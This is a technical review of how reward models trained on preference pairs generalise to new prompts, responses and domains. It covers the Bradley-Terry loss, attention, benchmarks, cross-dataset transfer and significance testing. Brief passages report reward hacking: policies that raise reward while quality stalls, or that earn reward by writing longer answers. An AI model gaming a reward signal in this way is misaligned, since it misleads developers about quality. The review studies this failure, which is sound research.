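# Do reward models trained on preference pairs generalise, and does training their attention help?

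## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use these scores when no simple rule separates a good answer from a bad one, as with advice, summaries or conversation. They train the reward model on people's choices between two answers, then use its scores to train or select another language model, called the policy. The policy will answer prompts that nobody has labelled, so the scores are of little use unless they stay accurate beyond the reward model's training data.

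Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the three-step recipe that much later work follows. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each of many prompts, people rank those answers, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers earn higher rewards. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, because the reward model scores the answers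 in place of people at that stage.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, while preference training covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

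### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses to it, labelled chosen and rejected. Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than grades. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. But each label carries little information. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would rank two longer answers. The choice of rejected responses also matters. If they are all obviously bad, the model may learn to avoid crude failures but learn nothing about subtle errors of fact.

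To turn such labels into a training signal, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

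P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the model gives the chosen response a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The sigmoid function σ turns this into a preference probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by widening the gap when the chosen response has the higher reward and reversing it when the rejected response does.

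Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. More generally, Zhao proves that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 2.0 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 1.0 on another.

The prompt is also identical on both sides of the subtraction, so a reward model could learn a response-only shortcut, a scoring rule that fits the training pairs while ignoring the prompt. Models do sometimes ignore relevant text. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) added criteria to the prompt that should have settled the judgement, including an instruction to give a random rating, and found that models sometimes made the same prediction as without the added criteria. Overall, though, added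 context improved the models' performance.

### How a transformer produces the score

The usual reward model is a decoder transformer, a network that generates text from left to right. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. In a text generator, an output layer converts the final hidden state of the last token into probabilities for the next token. A reward model instead has a linear head, which multiplies each number in that hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a single value. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, writes this as R(x, y) = W·h, where h is the hidden state of the last token in the combined prompt and response, and W is the head.

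The last token is usually an end-of-text marker. The network also computes outputs at all the earlier tokens, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards them in training and in use. To affect the reward, anything the model has extracted from a long conversation and answer must therefore be present in the last token's hidden state.

Attention is the operation that brings it there. In each layer, every token's hidden state passes through three learned matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and divides it by the square root of d, the length of these vectors, to keep the scores in a workable range. The softmax function then converts one token's scores into positive shares that add up to one. With all queries stacked in a matrix Q and all keys in K:

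attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

If a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, its attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer mixes the three tokens' value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the token's hidden state. It runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

A decoder adds a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. Response tokens can attend to the prompt, but prompt tokens cannot attend to the response, and only the last token can attend to the entire sequence. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so the prompt can influence the reward only that way. This influence may be indirect, since a response token can take up information from the prompt in an early layer and pass it to the last token in a later one. A low attention weight from the last token to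 the prompt therefore does not prove that the reward ignores the prompt.

A reward model processes the two responses of a pair separately, so tokens in one response cannot attend to tokens in the other. In the code Lambert gives, the model runs once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected response, and the loss then subtracts one score from the other. Zang regards this separation as a defect because the model cannot compare a phrase in one response with its counterpart in the other. Separate processing is useful in practice, though, because reinforcement learning needs a score for a single response on its own.

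*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which have the head described above, from implicit and generative ones. An implicit reward model is a policy trained directly on the preference pairs. Its reward depends on how much more likely it is to produce a response than a reference model is. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text, or through the probability it assigns to particular tokens. If its prompt contains both answers, it can attend from one to the other.

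### Four kinds of shift

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Sources can differ in several ways, which place different demands on a reward model.

A reward model can be tested on new prompts for the same task. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of people had labelled both sets, so a change of raters could not explain a drop in accuracy.

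Lin and colleagues tested a change in response style by keeping the prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, and having a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters write new answers. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original collection's protocol. The reward model then had to rank answers with another model's typical phrasing, length and layout.

In a new subject domain, a reward model has to judge responses by different features. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on chat, instruction following and summarisation, and left code and reasoning to future work. Choosing between two computer programs would be a new domain for these models, because the features of a good summary are of little use in judging whether a program runs.

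The criteria for preferring one answer to another can change even when the prompt and both answers stay the same. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. The same two answers should be ranked in opposite orders for the two products, but a model trained on fixed pairs learns one implicit standard and applies it to both.

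In that last case, redirecting attention can help only if the criterion appears somewhere in the input. Zhou and Li include it in the prompt. One of their prompts requests a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another requests an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, and each has a different correct response. A model can therefore succeed on both only if it takes the prompt into account.

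*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reported that reward models become less accurate under distribution shift, when the data differ from what they were trained on. It also examined calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual rate of success. Unfamiliar prompts hardly affected calibration. Responses moderately unlike the training data made the reward models overconfident, but very unfamiliar responses did not. Moderately unfamiliar responses are therefore a particular hazard in RLHF, which routinely produces them.

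### Why RLHF creates its own shift

The reward model usually trains on answers from the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning then changes that model, so its answers resemble the labelled ones less with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the well-known result that the reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or declines. The paper also shows that more data of the same sort may not fix the problem. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the fine-tuned model's original answers will generally differ from the version that best fits its later answers, however many pairs there are.

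The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's distribution of answers moves away from the fine-tuned model's. This keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that were labelled for the reward model, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. Ouyang and colleagues noted that fresh comparisons can also be collected on the current policy and used to train a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models.

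Ackermann and colleagues instead reweighted the existing pairs towards answers the current policy was likely to give, and retrained the reward model on them. They tested this on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Some of the gain came from a second change, which was to measure the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

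Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution and C, which is never below 1, grows as the policy's prompts and answers depart from that distribution. C is itself at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in the policy. If those factors are 2 and 3, a typical error of 0.05 on familiar data permits an error of up to 0.30 in use. The bound describes a worst case, and developers cannot read L off pairwise labels. It also assumes one fixed true reward, so it covers new prompts and new answers but not a change in the criteria themselves.

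### The question about attention

If the prompt reaches the reward only through attention, it seems natural to train the attention directly. Attention-focused training adds a loss term that acts on the reward model's attention scores, or on the queries and keys that produce them. Zang, for instance, computes attention maps from the reward model's queries and keys and trains them to match those of a second network. Suppose two reward models start from the same network and train on the same preference pairs, one with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and the other with such a term added. Their pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. If the added term changes where the second model attends on the source data, is that model also more accurate than the first on domains absent from training?

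Trained attention improves generalisation only if the new attention pattern persists on unfamiliar text and the reward depends on it there. A head can place a large weight on the right phrase but pass on a value that barely changes the final score. Accuracy might also improve because the extra loss term constrains the network in some general way, regardless of where it directs attention. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to measure attention and accuracy together on the new domain, and compare the proposed term with a different constraint of similar strength.

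Human raters' attention is separate from the model's attention. Zhao lists fatigue, expertise and the wording of instructions among the influences on preference labels, and a rater who skims the prompt may well choose the wrong response. Better rating conditions would correct the labels, but a model can neglect the prompt even when every rater has read it carefully. Attention-focused training changes how the network processes the text without changing the labels.

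## How generalisation is measured and how often it fails

Researchers test reward models on fixed public benchmarks, on datasets other than the one used for training, and in practice, by using the models' scores to train or select a policy. A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Fixed benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the pairs come from existing chatbot tests, while others contrast a correct program with a buggy one or test whether a request calls for a refusal.

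RewardBench scores are now too high to separate good models well. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same preference pairs. The smallest scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving most prompts one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published results, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%.

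Two of the six domains test whether reward models use the prompt. In the Focus domain, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and answers to the rewritten version served as wrong answers to the original. In the precise instruction following domain, each prompt contains a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and only one of the four responses obeys it. A shortcut that uses only the response should help little in either domain. The best model scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions, so it was much better at rejecting off-topic answers than answers that broke a stated constraint.

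Another domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise RLHF could push a policy towards always answering "red" without making it more accurate.

RM-Bench tests whether style interferes with a reward model's scoring of content. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected responses. Each set of three has one concise response, one in detailed plain text and one in detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every chosen response with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the chosen response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the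 rejected response is more elaborate.

A model that always preferred more elaborate formatting would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. If it chose randomly on the normal comparisons, it would average 50%, the same as guessing, so the hard score is more informative than the average. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported results for nearly 40 reward models, and even the best at the time struggled to beat chance when the worse response had the more elaborate formatting.

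Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB* to cover 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. They took about 3,200 prompts from real users, collected responses from 14 language models, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade each response, which produced more than 18,000 pairs. RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must score one good response above all the worse ones in a list. Each list has at least two worse responses, so guessing succeeds at most a third of the time.

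GPT-4o had the highest overall score on RMB in 2024, at 73.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness, with 83.8% on pairs and 70.5% on best-of-N, but scored only 51.8% on best-of-N for harmlessness. In a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78.0% of the harmlessness comparisons. A reward model that scores well above those levels is partly matching GPT-4 Turbo where people would disagree with it.

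### A benchmark that rules out the response-only shortcut

RMGAP, which Zhou and Li released in May 2026, tests whether a reward model changes its ranking of responses when the prompt calls for a different one. For each of its 1,097 instances, language models wrote four responses to one original prompt that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to fit only that response. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164 prompts.

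Each response is therefore correct for one of the four new prompts and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so its accuracy would be exactly 25% when choosing among four and exactly 50% on pairs, the same as guessing.

Of the 24 model configurations Zhou and Li tested, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model prompted to rank the responses, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%, just ahead of the Skywork model at 49.16%. These models clearly used the prompt, but when choosing among four responses, even the best picked a wrong one about half the time.

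The benchmark also measures consistency, the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt produce the same ranking. The Skywork model scored 57.95% and Qwen3-235B scored 16.34%. Consistency means little without accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt and ranked only by the responses would be perfectly consistent. The two implicit reward models in the main results were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, but their pairwise accuracy was 54% to 55%.

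RMGAP also has limits. Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, and the correct response differs from the others mainly in style. Zhou and Li did not test whether a reward model's high score on RMGAP leads to a better policy.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

A reward model can score the right response higher for the wrong reason. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, give the example of two answers about mitochondria, one short and accurate, the other long and inaccurate. A model that scores the first higher may be rewarding accuracy, brevity or both. To separate such qualities, they froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its final hidden state to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

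The best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6% on the easier version of this test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with no reward training, averaged 75.2%. Much of the information was therefore available without that training. A classifier can also find information that the reward barely uses, so success on this test does not show what determines the reward.

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *UXBench Pro* that RMB and RewardBench 2 still rely on curated preference data and mainly measure correctness or usefulness for alignment. Neither benchmark tests whether a reward model captures what different users want from the same answer.

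### Whether a benchmark is new to the model

Whether test data are out-of-distribution depends on the training data. *RewardBench* described its queries as out-of-distribution, but they are not for a reward model trained on similar pairs. Many public reward models are trained on large mixtures of data, which makes it hard to judge how much the training and test data overlap.

Malik and colleagues partly addressed this problem by taking about 70% of their prompts from previously unreleased messages from real users and checking the benchmark for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. The unreleased prompts were new to reward models trained before the benchmark came out, but developers can train later models on them. RMGAP starts from prompts in public tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, so a model may have been trained on the underlying problems even though the responses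 and tailored prompts are new.

Some methods use part of a benchmark during development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) took 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop its evaluation method, leaving 1,263 for testing. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) used the first 130 examples in each RewardBench category for training and the rest for testing. Both kept the test cases separate, so their results are legitimate, but they are in-distribution. Comparing them with the score of a model that had no such examples would mean comparing different tasks.

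Developers can also fit a reward model to a benchmark without training on it. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose among reward models, which is common and sensible. But if a team tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will tend to overstate how well it does elsewhere.

A ranking of public models cannot show which training method generalises best, because the models also differ in data, size and starting network. A controlled experiment has to use the same training pairs for every method and test on data that the researchers know comes from a different source.

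### Training on one dataset and testing on others

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, with three preference datasets on helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a reward model on one dataset, using no data from the others, and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same group.

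Their main question was whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. They split each training set in half, trained a small "teacher" (1 or 1.7 billion parameters) on the original labels in one half, and used it to label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter "student" only on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the same 8-billion-parameter models on the original, or gold, labels, which is the closest match to ordinary reward model training.

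The protocol has three main measures of how the student compares with its teacher. Let A_teacher(S, T) be the pairwise accuracy of a teacher trained on source S and tested on target T, and define A_student in the same way:

raw gain = A_student(S, S) − A_teacher(S, S)

OOD gain = A_student(S, T) − A_teacher(S, T)

net transfer score = OOD gain − max(0, A_teacher(S, S) − A_student(S, S))

The last term penalises a student that improves on the target but falls below its teacher on the source. For example, the Qwen teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.74% on that dataset and its student 72.68%, a raw gain of −3.06 points. On UltraFeedback the teacher scored 67.42% and the student 67.59%, an OOD gain of 0.17. The net transfer score is therefore 0.17 − 3.06 = −2.89.

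These measures suit the study's main question but can be misleading about absolute performance. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 had an OOD gain of 1.46 points on Anthropic Helpful, but its accuracy there was only 54.4% because its teacher scored only 53.0%. An older measure, the share of the gap between the teacher and the gold-label model that the student closes, is even less stable. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, that gap was only 0.08 points, so a student that beat its teacher by 0.82 points closed more than 1,000% of it.

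Raw accuracy is more useful for judging ordinary reward models. The two tables below give the accuracy of the gold-label models in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the Llama model first and the Qwen model second.

| Trained on (helpfulness) | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
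| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on (harmlessness) | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.4 points. Part of that drop occurred because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test, on which even a Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6%. The fair measure of the loss from failing to transfer is the gap between the two models on Anthropic Helpful, which is 11.7 points before rounding.

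This loss averaged 5.22 points over all 24 transfers. Calculated from the accuracies in the tables, the mean loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 points for harmlessness. All 12 helpfulness transfers lost accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself by 3 to 7 points, so training on the target's own data does not always give the highest accuracy.

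Students trained in the plainest way scored on average 6.37 points below a model trained on the target dataset's gold labels. The change of dataset accounts for 5.22 of those points and the weaker teacher's labels for the other 1.15. Le and colleagues propose a remedy, ANCHOR, which keeps the student's hidden states close to those of the pretrained model.

The experiment by Le and colleagues cannot show which difference between the datasets causes the loss, because several things change at once. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and its chosen responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's labels come from annotators choosing between two answers, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's rely on GPT-4. Lin and colleagues kept the same raters in their comparison.

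Simple shortcuts, such as preferring longer or shorter answers, can also transfer between datasets. The chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. Always choosing the longer answer would be right for about 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, and the gold-label models trained on HelpSteer3 did about the same there, scoring 61.0% and 58.4%. A preference for short answers would carry over from one harmlessness dataset to another, so good transfer within that group does not prove that a model has learned what makes an answer safe.

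Poor transfer also occurs beyond these datasets. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, concluded that many still perform poorly out of distribution. The problem was most common in scalar reward models. Performance can fall when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes.

### From accuracy to a better policy

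In use, a reward model scores whatever the current policy writes, so its accuracy on a benchmark's responses may be irrelevant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a set of prompts and a distribution of response pairs, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy if either changes.

The most direct test is to train policies with different reward models and compare their answers. Researchers often ask a strong language model such as GPT-4o to choose the better answer to each prompt, then report the win rate, wins divided by wins plus losses. If one policy wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 62.5%. This test measures the outcome developers want, but it is expensive, and its results also depend on the starting policy, the reinforcement learning settings and the judge.

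A language model used as a judge can share a reward model's bias towards style. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to compare two RLHF recipes, and evaluated the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with a language model as judge. The first recipe scored higher than the second without a statistical correction for style (50.8 against 48.7), but lower with it (45.8 against 46.6).

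Best-of-N sampling takes less compute to test, because it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Le and colleagues simulated this with four candidates per prompt from UltraFeedback. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback picked the best candidate 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a student trained on HelpSteer3, 44.2% for one trained on Anthropic Helpful, and 25% for random guessing. The HelpSteer3 student did slightly better than the Anthropic Helpful student even though its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (69.6% against 70.3%).

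Selecting the best of many responses is a harder test of a reward model than comparing pairs, because one badly overrated response can be chosen over all the better ones. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses to a prompt perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, but the response it selects as the best is the worst of the 1,000. Reinforcement learning creates a similar risk, since it moves the policy towards whatever earns a high reward, including responses that the reward model overrates.

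Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of the final policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), two versions of a reward model had accuracies of 77.9% and 74.2%, but the less accurate one produced the better policy after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the way accuracy was measured affected how well it predicted policy quality.

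*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse performance after RLHF. This does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because when all the models under comparison score well, the remaining differences may reflect quirks of the benchmark more than usefulness.

Newer benchmarks have a better record of predicting policy performance, at least in the papers that introduced them. *RM-Bench* reported a strong correlation with policy performance, and Huo and colleagues found one between their six-quality test and the results of reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues found that RMB scores rose with performance in best-of-N sampling on other benchmarks, and that the best-of-N part of RMB predicted that performance better than the pairwise part. These studies used different policies and tasks, so their correlations are not directly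 comparable.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N performance well but were a weaker guide to RLHF performance. In RLHF, a reward model worked best when it came from the same family of language models as the policy, and a mismatch could make the result significantly worse. A benchmark score cannot reflect this mismatch because the benchmark does not include the policy.

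The evidence supports using accuracy to reject bad reward models but not to choose among good ones. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy.

### Unfamiliar prompts during RLHF

Wang and colleagues also found that adding prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because the rewards became inaccurate or misleading. They avoided this shift in prompts by running RLHF on a subset of the prompts from the reward model's own preference data, so that only the responses were new.

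They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers more reliably than a reward model can score them. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts reduced performance on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best Arena-Hard results after correction for style. With the smallest, the policy tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers, but response lengths stayed much steadier with the largest. The policy trained with the largest also scored about 3% higher on the 2025 AIME, although the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on programming tests.

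The smallest reward model needed extra safeguards to keep training stable. A KL penalty alone kept it stable for 350 steps. Changing how the training loss was averaged across responses and limiting extreme rewards extended this to 950 steps. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model was stable without any of these measures.

These results show that a larger reward model can make RLHF more robust. They are weaker evidence that size improves generalisation to new prompts, since the comparison did not separate accuracy on unfamiliar prompts from accuracy on familiar ones. The larger models were also more accurate on RewardBench and less sensitive to style. Still, the experience shows that poor generalisation can halt policy training altogether, which is a more serious problem than losing a few points of accuracy.

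### Sampling error and paired tests

Many differences between reward models are small enough to arise by chance. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent test pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 60% on 2,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 57.9% to 62.1%.

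Scores on smaller subsets are much less precise. The Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, so the best model's score of 66.3% has a standard error of 3.7 points. *RM-R1* (2025) lists only 129 chat prompts in RM-Bench, compared with 529 for mathematics.

The formula assumes that test pairs are independent, but often they are not. RM-Bench draws nine comparisons from each prompt, and RMGAP has twelve prompts about the same four responses. A model that scores one response wrongly may get several related comparisons wrong, so treating each comparison as a separate observation makes the result look more precise than it is. On RMGAP, the 0.11-point gap between the top two best-of-four scores is about 14 of 13,164 prompts, far too few to tell which model is better.

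When two models are scored on the same pairs, comparing their separate confidence intervals discards useful information. Suppose model A gets 1,200 of 2,000 pairs right and model B gets 1,240, a difference of 2 percentage points. If they had been tested on separate sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points, and the result would be inconclusive.

But pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. What matters is the pairs on which only one is right. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses these counts. If only B is right on b pairs and only A is right on c pairs:

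z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If b is 70 and c is 30, then z is 40 / √100 = 4, which is strong evidence that B is better. If b is 420 and c is 380, the difference in accuracy is still 2 points, but z is only 1.4, which could easily happen by chance. The two accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so readers can run the test only if researchers publish the results for each pair, or at least b and c.

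A significant result shows that one trained model is better than another on pairs of that kind, but not that its training method is better, because retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change its accuracy. In the main accuracy results of Le and colleagues, the standard deviation across three seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 points. Testing whether a new loss term improves generalisation therefore requires several training runs with and without the term, all tested on the same pairs.

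## Why fitting preference pairs need not transfer

A reward model can rank its training pairs well and still fail in a new domain, because many different scoring rules fit the same pairs but diverge on other data. We cannot tell from a low training loss which of these rules the model has learned.

### What the loss leaves free

As Zhao proved, adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. If r is any reward and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then:

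r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives c(x) no gradient, and preference pairs constrain only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. c(x) also does not affect pairwise accuracy or best-of-N selection, since both compare responses to one prompt.

The offset c(x) matters when developers compare scores across prompts or models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. That median is meaningless if each model has its own offset, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which keeps the offset near zero.

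The offset is useful when choosing the best 30% of a pool of answers to many different prompts, a case that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined in *Poolwise*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without a loss term that matched its average score on each prompt to the average human rating. The version without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the pool had a mean rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

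They also tested public reward models trained on pairs. Subtracting each prompt's average score left every within-prompt ranking intact but lowered the rating of the selected answers by 0.15 to 0.33 points. The averages therefore contained information about quality, even though the pairwise loss does not require it. This information may have come from the starting network or arisen as a side effect of learning to rank.

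Comparing answers to different prompts also stops c(x) from cancelling. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labels for these comparisons, using a reward model instead of human annotators. Training on these labels produced better reward models than training on same-prompt labels, mainly when the answers to each prompt were too similar in quality to provide much training signal.

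The prompt still matters after the cancellation. A reward can be written as c(x) + s(y) + m(x, y), where c depends only on the prompt, s scores the response on its own, and m scores how well the response suits the prompt. Only c cancels, and some training objectives try to separate s from m. The ordinary loss does not distinguish between them, so if s alone ranks most training pairs correctly, training does little to make the model learn m.

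### The response-only shortcut in numbers

Suppose a response-only scorer ranks correctly every pair that the responses settle by themselves, and guesses on the rest. If a share q of the pairs needs the prompt:

accuracy = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

If 90% of the training pairs can be decided from the responses alone, q is 0.1 and the scorer reaches 95% accuracy. In a domain where half the pairs need the prompt, it reaches 75%. A model that used the prompt perfectly would score 100% in both, so its lead would grow from 5 points to 25. RMGAP is the extreme case, where q is 1 and the scorer gets 50%.

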